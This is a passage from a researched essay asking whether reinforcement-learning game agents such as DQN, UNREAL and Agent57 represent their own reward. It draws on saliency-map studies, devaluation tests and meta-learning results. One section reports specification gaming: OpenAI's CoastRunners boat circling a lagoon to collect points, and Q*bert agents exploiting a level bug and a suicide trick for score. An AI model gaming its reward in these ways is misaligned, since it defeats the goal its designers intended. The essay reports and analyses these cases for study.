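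Sygnowski and Michalewski also tried giving the network the memory from every frame of the last move, which would have let it detect a change in the score total partway through, but its scores didn't improve. When they combined the memory with the screen, the best networks scored 144 in Breakout and 1,700 in Seaquest, both lower than the scores of the network that used the screen alone.

Sygnowski and Michalewski then looked at the first-layer weights of the four-layer network to see which bytes mattered most. These were roughly bytes 95 to 105 in Breakout and 90 to 105 in Seaquest. They didn't work out what those bytes store and left the search for critical ones to future work, so we can't tell from the weights whether the score was among them.

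They did conclude that their agents did not pick up more abstract features of the games, such as the counters for oxygen and rescued divers in Seaquest. Those counters were in the input as plain numbers, and the player loses a submarine when its oxygen runs out. If the networks failed to pick up a number that affects survival, there is little reason to assume they picked up the score.

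## What trained agents did with the displayed score

Researchers first used saliency maps to look for signs that trained agents relied on the score digits, and later altered the display to see how play was affected.

### Breakout and the second wall

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) examined DQNs trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. The score digits stood out in their gradient saliency maps of several games, and they concluded that DQN was basing its value estimates on the digits.

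Zahavy and colleagues thought that reliance on the displayed score might explain why the best Breakout agents of the time scored only around 450. A full wall of bricks is worth 448 points. A player who clears it gets a second wall, and clearing both gives 896, which they take as the maximum. According to them, only the score distinguishes the second screen from the first, so a network that ignored the digits should play both equally well. A network whose estimates depended on seeing low scores might make errors when the same wall appeared with a score of 448.

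Zahavy and colleagues' data suggest another reason for the stall. The agent kept returning to screens with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them. An agent stuck like this will often finish just short of 448, whether or not the digits affect its play. An average near 450 could also come from a mix of games that ended before the agent cleared the first wall and games that went well into the second. The team suggested training an agent without the score pixels but didn't do it.

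Their maps also show only what affects the value estimate, which can change without changing the agent's move. If new digits raise the Q-values of all four Breakout actions by 0.3, the digits will light up on the map, but the program will still pick the same action because the order of the values hasn't changed.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tested Breakout agents more directly in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents with each of four methods: DQN, its variant QR-DQN, PPO, and A2C, a close relative of A3C. Then they recoloured parts of the screen and measured the change in average score over ten games.

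At some stages of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their usual score when the bricks were recoloured, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

This test changed the colour of the digits but not the number they showed, so a network that had learned the digits' shapes might have coped. However, the DQN agents collapsed when the bricks changed colour, even though the bricks kept their shapes. If the agents had depended as heavily on the digits, recolouring the digits should have hurt them too. The result doesn't show what happens at the second wall, because these agents reached only about 200 points.

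Beylier and colleagues also tracked how saliency was spread over the on-screen objects during training. In all four methods, the share on the displayed score and the bricks fell early on, while the share on the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. In the DQN and QR-DQN agents, saliency later shifted back to the bricks.

### Changing the digits in Amidar

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the displayed score. They trained an A2C agent, whose network had the same basic design as DQN's, for 40 million steps on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the player's yellow figure almost always stood out, and the displayed score was often just as salient.

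Atrey and colleagues suggested two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward. Or, because Amidar plays out the same way whenever the player makes the same moves, the agent might have memorized which move worked at each score during training.

To test this, the researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of some Atari games that lets them set any part of the game's state. They altered only the displayed score, in four ways, and averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play for each alteration. They also measured how much the reward and the score's saliency differed from those in unaltered games, and calculated the correlation between the two differences. A correlation of 1 would mean the differences always moved together, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship.

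| Display | What the network saw | Correlation between change in reward and change in saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.04 |
| Counting down | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 less at every step | 0.12 |
| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
| Reset | Back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |

The agent's total reward differed from normal with all four displays, usually because the agent died earlier. Atrey and colleagues single out the random numbers and the resets, where the score did not change in an orderly way, as the displays that degraded play. However, the saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way with every display, so the saliency maps alone could not have shown which displays would hurt the agent.

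Even the highest correlation, 0.27, means that the change in saliency accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the change in reward. These correlations come from a method that hides whole objects and measures the effect on the network's output. Blurring small regions instead gave correlations between −0.10 and −0.02.

The paper's main text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix shows that for the hidden-object method, all but one are significant. The exception is the fixed display, with a p-value of 0.20. The p-values match a sample of 1,000, the number of steps, but consecutive steps of the same games are far from independent, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

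The way Atrey and colleagues handled early deaths could also have produced some of the correlation. When an agent died before step 1,000, they kept its last reward total for the remaining steps and set the saliency to zero. An early death therefore lowered both figures, even if the saliency of the digits had nothing to do with the death.

Still, since only the digits changed, this experiment shows that they affected how the agent played. Neither explanation fits the pattern of damage neatly. If the agent had strictly matched each score to a stage of the game, a display stuck at 120 should have done about as much harm as random numbers, because it would have kept indicating the same stage. If the agent had treated a rising score as a good sign, a display that fell at every step should have been among the most harmful. The random numbers and the resets both made the display jump to small scores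 that the agent had seen in training, at moments when those scores were wrong. That would mislead a network that used the score to tell how far the game had progressed, but it doesn't explain why the fixed display seems to have done less harm.

### A Sonic agent that saw only the scoreboard

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a clearer case of reliance on the display. Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a side-scrolling running and jumping game, and tested them on 11 levels the agents had never seen. The reward was the distance the character moved to the right, and it did not depend on the score shown on the screen, which counts other things.

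The saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 reward.

This is possible because the levels don't change. If the same moves always lead to the same place, an agent can learn when to jump from the elapsed time, without seeing what it is jumping over. But the scoreboard looks the same at the start of every level, so some of the moves this agent learned must have suited many levels.

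Song and colleagues also trained agents on the normal picture with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. They did this for two network designs, one like DQN's and a deeper one called IMPALA, and measured the average reward on the unseen levels:

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard blacked out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-style | 1,052 | 1,141 | +8% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | +11% |

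The gains were about two and three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. They are real but modest, perhaps because other things on screen showed how far the character had gone. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the character moves forwards and stayed visible with the black rectangle in place.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that the agent relies on something in the picture that correlates with progress during training but doesn't affect how the game works. This could also explain why Michaud and colleagues found the opposite in Atari games, where agents trained without the score digits did worse. Those agents were tested on the same game they had trained on, so the score was still useful as a clock.

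### A place marker or something good

These results can be interpreted in two ways. A network that used the digits could have used them as a clock or place marker, to infer how far the game had got and so which move usually came next or how much reward remained. Or it could have tracked its score as something good in itself.

The Sonic agent is strong evidence that digits can serve as a place marker. The scoreboard did not display the reward, so the agent could not have used it to track how much reward it had earned. It could, however, use the scoreboard to gauge time and progress.

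In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) found signs of a similar use. They built a version of Pong with two balls. The agent earned a point for getting the first ball past the opponent, as usual. The second ball passed through the opponent, and the agent earned a point for each hit. It lost a point for missing either ball.

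They then put 50 trained A2C agents in situations where both balls arrived at once, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Each agent faced the same 100 situations with every combination of displayed scores, from 0 to 40 for itself and 0 to 20 for the opponent, which gave 861 combinations and 86,100 choices per agent. Within each situation, only the displayed scores changed, so any consistent difference between combinations came from the digits.

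The displayed digits influenced which ball the agents hit, but the effect differed between groups. The game ended at 41 points, and one group mostly went for the first ball until their own displayed score got close to 40, then tended to go for the second. In another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent's displayed score was above or below 10.

The switch near 40 makes sense if the network uses the digits to detect that the game is about to end, which nothing else on the screen shows. The second ball gives its point as soon as the paddle touches it, while the first has to get past the opponent. With one point left to win, the second ball is probably the quicker and safer choice. A network that estimates the return accurately would make this switch without valuing the number itself. The dividing line at 10 has no such obvious use and may be a habit those agents happened to learn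 in training.

The study gives better evidence of where the digits shifted the agents' choices than of how much they shifted them. Beylier and colleagues put each agent's preferences on a common scale before grouping the agents, so an agent whose choices shifted slightly could look the same as one whose choices shifted a lot.

A display can also predict reward more directly. In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to overtake a certain number of cars each day, and a counter shows how many are left. After the last one, there is no more reward until the next day. In 2018, Yang and colleagues reported that their agent's saliency moved from the cars to the counter when 13 cars remained. They wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance", but the shift can also be explained by the counter helping the network estimate the return, because it shows when the rewards will stop.

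The evidence that an agent tracked its score as something good is much weaker. It is mainly that the score is sometimes salient, which would be equally likely if the agent used the score only as a place marker. Atrey and colleagues came closest to testing this with the falling display, which was not one of the two displays they singled out as harmful.

In a game that ends at a fixed score, like the two-ball Pong, accurate estimates of the return should instead fall as the agent's score approaches 41, because fewer points are left to win. If a network treated a higher number as good in itself, its estimates should rise. The published results show how strongly the digits affected the networks but not whether they raised or lowered the value estimates, so they don't distinguish the two cases.

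Some agents may attend to a score that they don't need. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a strong Pong agent whose saliency map kept highlighting the scoreboard, although the opponent plays the same way whatever the score is. The researchers trained a new kind of DQN on recordings of that agent's play, with the scoreboard and the opponent's side of the screen hidden. It won by an average of 21.0 points, the largest margin possible, compared with 20.8 for the agent it learned from.

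So an agent can play Pong perfectly without seeing the score. In their other experiments, Li and colleagues always covered the score together with something else, such as half of the ring in Boxing or the radar in ChopperCommand, so the results can't show how much the score matters by itself. An ordinary DQN trained on the covered Pong screen lost by 20.8 points after a million steps. Agents of this kind began to improve only after about three million, but hiding the opponent could easily account for the slow start.

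### What a saliency map can't show

Saliency maps can find a cue that a network uses. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by planting a cue. They encoded a strong player's preferred move at each moment as a row of brighter and darker pixels at the top of the screen. One set of networks learned to copy the strong player with these hints, while a control set got random pixels in the same place. Both played at least as well as a human, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. Saliency maps showed that only the first set depended on the hint pixels.

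Like the score digits, the hint pixels sat at the top of the screen. They had nothing to do with the game itself and indicated what the network should do next. A map that highlighted them showed that the network used them, but Greydanus and colleagues knew the pixels' purpose only because they had added them. Nobody added the score digits to give the network particular information, so the same highlight on the score doesn't reveal whether the network used it as a clock, as a sign that the game was nearly over, or as a record of success.

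The method also discards the direction of the effect. Greydanus and colleagues use occlusion maps, and for each blurred patch they calculate:

saliency = ½ × (value estimate for the original screen − value estimate for the blurred screen)²

The result is 0.08 whether blurring the digits lowers the estimate from 2.0 to 1.6 or raises it from 2.0 to 2.4. Because the change is squared, the map can't show whether the digits had been pushing the estimate up or down.

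Blurring also creates images that could never occur in the game. When a score of 31 is blurred into a grey smudge, the network receives an input it never learned to respond to, rather than a different score. Atrey and colleagues avoided this problem in Amidar by changing the score in the game's state and letting the game draw it normally.

Researchers have drawn firm conclusions from saliency maps despite these limits. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps, and the papers included further experiments for only three of the claims. One of the untested claims was that agents attend to the score because it is important for calculating the value of a situation.

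### An experiment that could separate the two readings

Breakout already comes close to testing whether a network pursues the displayed score, because reward clipping separates that score from the reward. A network that did so should go after the 7-point bricks in the top row more than the clipped reward justifies. But a network also has reason to aim for the top row under the clipped reward, because a ball that gets above the wall breaks many bricks in quick succession.

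A modified version could remove this problem. Each brick would give a reward of 1, but bricks on the left half of the wall would add 7 to the display and bricks on the right half would add 1. The display would start at a random number in each game, so that it no longer showed how far the game had progressed. DQN tended to dig its tunnel on the left in the games Zahavy and colleagues studied, so half of the agents would need to train with the sides swapped.

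If agents use the digits only as a place marker, they should stop depending on them in this version and show no preference for the 7-point side. A preference that switched sides with the 7s would be hard to explain unless the displayed score itself attracted the agents. DQN's learning rule gives no reason to expect such a preference.

A second test would use frozen networks trained on ordinary Breakout. Researchers would show them the same ball, paddle and bricks with different scores, as in the two-ball Pong, and record the Q-values as well as the chosen move. The score would rise in some of the four-screen stacks and fall or stay the same in others. If the network uses the digits as a place marker, its Q-values should depend mainly on the number shown. If it treats a rising score as good, its Q-values should go up whenever the score has just risen, and by about as much at 331 as at 31.

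## Whether predicting future reward counts as representing reward

The most serious objection to the claim that Atari agents had no representation of their own reward is that a DQN's Q-values arguably represent it. Each Q-value is a forecast of discounted, clipped reward, and the program picks its moves by comparing these forecasts. This would be true even if the network ignored the score digits.

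Much of it is right. A barometer's needle follows the weather, but the barometer does nothing with the needle, while DQN acts on its Q-values. An observer can even recover the reward from them. If the Q-values are accurate and the game involves no chance, then:

r = Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′)

An observer can calculate the reward by rearranging the learning target. Suppose a Breakout network gives its move a value of 2.584, and its highest value in the next situation is 1.60. The observer multiplies 1.60 by 0.99 and subtracts the result from 2.584 to get a reward of 1, so a brick must have broken. The frozen network keeps no record of its last output, which this subtraction needs, and its training never required it to calculate the reward.

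### One number per action

A Q-value is a single total with no breakdown. A value of 0.37 could mean that a brick is certain to break a hundred steps from now or that there is a 37% chance of breaking one immediately. It doesn't show which event will be rewarded, when it will happen, or what produces the reward signal.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The best possible value of a square is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal, so Q-values show whether a move leads closer to the goal. But two squares that are both five steps away have the same value, about 0.95 if γ is 0.99, so a Q-value can't distinguish a move to one from a move to the other.

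The reward is just as ambiguous, because an observer who guesses wrongly where each move leads can put that guess into the formula above and still get rewards that fit the Q-values exactly. The observer in the Breakout example got a reliable answer only because they had the real next screen.

### Changing what the reward is worth

Animal psychologists have a test for whether an action depends on knowledge of its result. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a typical version. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less desirable by letting the rats fill up on them or by pairing the pellets with illness. They then let the rats press the lever again but deliver no pellets, so the rats can't learn anything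 new. A rat that presses to get a pellet should now press less, while a rat that presses from habit should carry on.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued pellet, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Daw and colleagues explain this habit with a stored number, much like a Q-value, that is "divorced from the outcomes themselves". The number for pressing the lever stays high because it contains no information about the pellet.

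*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports an experiment in which mice ate liquid food for 45 minutes before the test, either in the flavour they had earned by pressing or in a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had earned than after eating the other, so the result doesn't only reflect how full the animal is.

A DQN with frozen weights would fail the same test. If a researcher made the top-row bricks in Breakout worth −1 and left the picture unchanged, the network would keep breaking them, because it does not use the reward to choose its moves.

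Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome at the time. By this standard, a DQN trained to play Breakout, with its weights frozen, acts from habit.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the rat can learn about the devalued pellets before the test and the frozen network cannot. Failing the test also doesn't prove that an animal has no idea of the outcome, since a rat could know about the pellets and still press the lever from habit. Daw and colleagues cite evidence, which they consider less persuasive than the rest, that extensively trained rats still go to the food tray less when the pellets have lost their value.

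van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a fairer version for artificial agents, in which the learner stays on. An agent moves around a small grid with an exit at each end. One exit pays 4 and the other pays 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from most places. The researchers then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in the area around it, behind a one-way passage. The agent can discover that the exit now pays less, but it can't revisit the rest of the grid. Finally, they put it back in the middle and measure how much more training it needs before it heads for the other exit.

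They summarise the result as a regret, which is the number of training steps weighted by the share of test runs that still fail. These are the figures in thousands of steps, with the regret for learning the new task from scratch for comparison:

| Method | From scratch | After the two training stages |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, the method DQN builds on | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ), another model-free method | 30.1 | 14.9 |
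| Learned model of the grid, limited planning | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Learned model of the grid, full planning | 7.3 | 0 |

The agent with a learned model and full planning switched exits at once. It had stored the reward at each exit separately from the routes, so it could change one number and recalculate the best route. Q-learning had stored only the values of moves, and the values for moves in the middle of the grid still reflected the old reward of 4. It had to travel through those squares again to correct them.

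DQN might do somewhat better than this simple Q-learning program. Its replay memory holds records from the whole game, so DQN could carry a changed value back to earlier situations without playing through them again. But some of those records would contain the old reward, and the change would still take many weight updates.

An agent that adapts poorly may still have a separate estimate of reward. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports that two deep learning agents with learned models adapted poorly to local changes, as did MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with rewards it predicts.

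### Playing Frostbite to lose

People can change their goal in a game without retraining. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. A person who knows the game can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, get as close as possible to 300 without going over, beat a friend by only a little, or ignore the score and collect fish.

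Lake and colleagues write that a change of goal would devastate DQN's performance unless someone retrained the network. They report no experiment testing this, but for a frozen DQN the conclusion follows from its design, as it did for devaluation.

A programmer could make DQN pick the action with the lowest Q-value instead of the highest. This would probably hurt its score, but it isn't the same as playing for the lowest score, because each Q-value assumes that the program will make the best moves afterwards. Aiming for a score of exactly 300 is harder still, because the player has to know the current total and how many points the next event will add, and reward clipping removes the size of each reward from the training targets.

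DQN trained on Frostbite for about 924 hours of game time and reached less than 10% of the professional tester's score. Two members of Lake's team each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, practiced for at most 20 minutes, and then matched or beat the tester's average of 4,335 points.

One reviewer of their paper objected that people and DQN are solving different tasks, because people approach a new game with a great deal of knowledge. That is a fair point about learning speed. This knowledge also helps explain why people change goals so easily, since a person learns what a score is long before playing Frostbite and can then decide to aim for a low one. DQN started with random weights and trained only on Frostbite.

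Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the colour or look of objects would ruin DQN's play. Later work supports the broader point that game agents adapt badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents' scores dropped on most of 32 variations of 17 Atari games, even though the variations were designed to be simpler than the originals. Because these tests changed the games but kept the same goals, they show how narrow the learned play was but don't show how the agents represented reward.

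### A boat that never finished the race

Some game agents look as if they care only about points. In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI described one in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. The agent was learning CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. It found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

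This is specification gaming, which means scoring well by a route the designers didn't intend. The higher return from that route is enough to explain the behaviour, although OpenAI's description of the agent as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success" makes it sound as though the agent understood the signal and chose it over the race.

Suppose the boat hits a target every ten steps and gets a reward of 1 each time. With γ at 0.99, circling forever has a return of about 10.5, counting from a hit. A bonus of 20 for finishing the race, 200 steps away, is discounted to about 2.7. A learner with accurate estimates will therefore favour the moves that keep the boat in the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) gives a similar explanation, that extra rewards along the route changed which policy was best.

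Agents gamed the score in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies, without forecasting it. One of the networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained by evolution strategies completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't move on to the next level. The platforms began blinking, and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit.

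The trick worked in only 8 of 30 test games, depending on how the game started, and the same network got a low score in the other 22. The researchers trained three networks on Q\*bert for the equivalent of five hours each, and the networks' average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The first average is about what a network would get by scoring close to a million in 8 of 30 games. The best average from the researchers' version of a rival evolution strategy was 12,775.

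Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found an agent that repeatedly jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to win back the lost life. They had let training episodes continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. DQN would have had trouble learning this one because its training targets leave out any reward that comes after the player loses a life.

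The Q\*bert networks had no Q-values, and their training used only total scores. The program ranked any copies that happened to make jumps that triggered the bug highest, and moved the next network's weights towards theirs. Although the search selected for high scores, the network only had to make the right jumps in response to the right screens.

An agent that wanted reward would also circle the lagoon or exploit the bug if it knew how, so the behaviour isn't evidence that an agent does or doesn't want reward. If the targets in the lagoon stopped giving points, an agent that understood this and wanted points would leave, while a frozen network with only the screen as input would keep circling as long as the picture looked the same.

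### Representation as a matter of degree

Defenders of the objection can reply that representation comes in degrees and the devaluation test is too strict. Researchers often take a similar view. Dolan and Dayan treat model-free and model-based control as the ends of a spectrum, and van Seijen and colleagues warn that labelling artificial agents as one or the other can stop being useful.

Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that falls between the two. One part of its network predicts which features of the game the agent will encounter, with later ones discounted. Another part learns a weight for how much reward goes with each feature. The agent multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results to get a Q-value.

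Suppose a goal ten steps away gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward. The discounted prediction of reaching the goal is about 0.90, so the value is also about 0.90. If the goal's reward rises to 3, the agent only has to change the weight from 1 to 3, and the value becomes 2.71. Kulkarni and colleagues made this change in a small maze and confirmed that updating the weights alone was enough to adjust the value estimate. A DQN would have to relearn the value of every step on the way to the goal.

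An agent like this can pass a devaluation test without a full model of its world. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that this kind of agent and one with a full model can both account for the classic animal results, because those experiments changed only the reward. If someone blocked the path to the goal instead, the stored predictions of what lies ahead would be out of date.

On this scale, DQN's Q-values carry information about reward, but only mixed with everything else that affects the return. The agent built by Kulkarni and colleagues has a separate quantity for reward that someone can change directly. DQN therefore predicts its return but represents its reward only in a weak sense.

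DQN's hidden layers might still contain more than its outputs do. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activity of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game situations and mapped the situations so that those with similar activity were close together. The situations formed groups within larger groups, so the team concluded that DQN learns an internal model of the game without being trained to. But grouping similar situations helps a network estimate the return and doesn't require it to predict what happens next.

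*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach to small DQNs that play Blackjack and LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. It focuses on the second-to-last layer, where the network's learned concepts are, because the meaning of the final layer is fixed in advance. The designers set up the final layer to output estimates of return, so those outputs are weak evidence of what the network learned on its own.

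Letcher and colleagues found that Q-values can contain much more information about a game than they seem to. They trained agents on several reward rules, then used the Q-values to work out where each move leads. Their program starts with a guess about the rules of movement and adjusts the guess until it agrees with the Q-values. In a grid of four rooms, one reward rule was enough to work out the movement rules when moves had predictable results, and four were enough when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course.

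But the program needs the reward rule as an input, so it extracts knowledge of movement, not of reward. The result also shows only that an outside program, like a probe, can find the information, not that the agent uses it.

To show that an agent uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see how the agent behaves. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in model of the game, and its network went through three rounds of calculation before each move. Linear probes could read from the network's activity which squares the agent would step on and which way it would push each box. Some of these plans changed as the agent worked, for example when a short route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers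 altered the plans inside the network, the agent's moves changed to match.

So model-free training can produce internal plans that guide behaviour, not only habits. DQN's network, however, has no memory and makes a single pass per move, which leaves much less room for planning. The two main concepts in the Sokoban study also describe where the agent and the boxes will go, not reward. Researchers could use the same method to test for a separate estimate of each target's value. They would look for such an estimate with a probe, lower it for one target, and see whether the agent took boxes to other targets instead.

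## Agents of the same period that did receive or model reward

DQN's network had no input for the reward and no memory to store it in, but these were design choices. From 2016 on, researchers built agents whose networks received each reward as an input, predicted the next reward, or did both. Several of these agents played Atari, so the claim that Atari-era agents had no representation of their own reward is true of only some designs.

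### Two arms that swap

A bandit is a game named after the slot machine. The player repeatedly picks one of several arms, and each arm pays out with its own probability. The writer Gwern Branwen used a two-armed bandit to dispute Turner's essay on reward.

Branwen compares two networks trained by the same learner. One takes no input and outputs only a choice of arm. The left arm gives the reward, so this network learns to pull left. If the arms swap after training stops, it keeps pulling left forever, because nothing that happens in the game can change its output.

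The other network is recurrent, so it passes a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. It also receives its past rewards, and it trains on games in which the arms sometimes swap. After a swap, it pulls the old arm perhaps five more times without reward and then switches, with its weights frozen throughout.

Waiting makes sense if even the good arm doesn't always pay. Suppose it pays 1 on half of all pulls, and the other arm never pays. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the arms swapped just after the last payoff, so the odds of a swap start at 1 to 19, or about 0.05. A 0 is certain if the arms have swapped and happens half the time if they haven't, so each 0 doubles the odds. In this run, the arms swap after the first pull:

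| Pull | Network without input | Recurrent network | Odds that the arms have swapped, given the recurrent network's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, pays 1 | left, pays 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | left, pays 0 | left, pays 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | left, pays 0 | left, pays 0 | 0.21 |
| 4 | left, pays 0 | left, pays 0 | 0.42 |
| 5 | left, pays 0 | left, pays 0 | 0.84 |
| 6 | left, pays 0 | left, pays 0 | 1.68 |
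| 7 | left, pays 0 | right, pays 1 | certain |
| 8 | left, pays 0 | right, pays 0 | certain |
| 9 | left, pays 0 | right, pays 1 | certain |

After the fifth 0, a swap has probably happened, so the recurrent network changes arms. It collects 3 points in nine pulls, and the other network collects 1. If learning were turned back on, the network without reward input would eventually change arms too, but only after many updates had undone its training.

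The recurrent network can decide when to switch without calculating odds. One number in its hidden state could count the pulls since the last payoff, while the weights, which stay fixed during play, hold a rule to switch when the count reaches five. Branwen points out that a programmer could replace the whole trained network with a short rule of this kind.

### Learning with frozen weights

Branwen's example is a thought experiment, but Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had already trained networks much like the recurrent network in it, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They gave an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, its last reward, its last choice and the number of the pull. It played rounds of 100 pulls on a two-armed bandit, with new payoff probabilities in each round.

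After 20,000 rounds of training, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new rounds. It lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for this game. These figures are averages over the best 5 of 100 training settings, so they show what such a network can learn but don't measure how reliably it does so.

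The researchers then removed only the reward input, and the network's performance fell to chance. Without its rewards, it had no information about which arm was better in the current round.

In another experiment, the payoff probabilities changed during a round, slowly in some rounds and quickly in others. The network could tell the two kinds of round apart only by its rewards. It again did better than the standard algorithms and a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. When payoffs changed quickly, its choices matched those of a learner that gives more weight to recent rewards.

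The network could also combine a reward with knowledge of how the game was laid out. In a task borrowed from neuroscience, one action led to room A 75% of the time and otherwise to room B, and a second action did the reverse. One room gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the room with the higher chance of reward changed between episodes.

Suppose the network takes the second action, lands in room A by luck, and receives a reward. Room A is now 90% likely to be the good room, so the first action has an expected reward of 0.66 and the second only 0.34. A habit learner would still repeat the second action, but the network switched to the first, as an agent with a model of the rooms would. Wang and colleagues found this surprising because they had trained the network with a model-free method, but they note that other explanations of the pattern are possible.

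Duan, Schulman and colleagues published the same idea in the same month in *RL²* (2016). Their recurrent network received the observation, the previous action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. It kept its hidden state across several episodes of the same problem and reset it when the problem changed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as two speeds of learning, with slow changes to the weights and fast changes to the hidden state.

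On bandits with five arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 78.7, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. But the same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that strategy's choices, so the shortfall came from the training method rather than the network's capacity.

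Neither team tested its networks on Atari. Duan and colleagues went as far as a three-dimensional maze, and Wang and colleagues used a task in which the network had to look at whichever of two photographs on a simulated screen was rewarded.

### Atari networks with a reward input

UNREAL, a DeepMind agent described in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), played Atari using an LSTM that received the processed image, the previous action and the latest reward at every step. Across 57 Atari games, its mean score was 880% of an expert human's, and its median was 250%. The A3C agent used for comparison received the same inputs.

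R2D2, a later DeepMind agent that combines DQN's learning method with an LSTM, also received its previous reward and action as inputs. So did Agent57, which builds on R2D2. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported that Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games.

Agent57 also responds to its score through a controller outside the network. The network learns 32 ways of playing, which differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards. Before each episode, the controller picks one based on the total score each has earned in recent episodes. It still does this during testing, so the agent can change how it plays from one episode to the next without changing the network's weights.

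*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) used a network with an LSTM for three-dimensional tasks, and DeepMind's released code for that network adds the last clipped reward to the LSTM's input. The Atari network had no LSTM and received only the four latest screens, as in DQN.

A reward input is less useful in Atari games than in a bandit task. The bandit's rewards changed from round to round, so each one gave the network new information. In Breakout, a brick of a given colour is worth the same number of points in every game. A network with memory could add up its rewards, but the total would help it little more than the on-screen score does. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report a version of UNREAL without the reward input, so their results don't show how much it helped.

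If someone made the top-row bricks in Breakout worth −1 after training, a frozen UNREAL network would receive the −1 as an input. But the network would not have learned to avoid whatever came before a negative reward, because Breakout never gives one. To adapt with frozen weights, a network needs both a reward input and training on games whose payoffs vary.

### Predicting the next reward

UNREAL also had an extra output that used three recent screens to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare in many games, the researchers chose training examples so that half contained one. Unlike the network that Michaud and colleagues trained, UNREAL had to make its prediction before the result appeared on the screen, so it couldn't rely on a change in the score display.

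UNREAL used these predictions only to train the image-processing layers that the predictor shared with the part of the network that chose moves. This training taught the layers to pick out features that come before a reward. The finished agent would make the same moves without the predictor.

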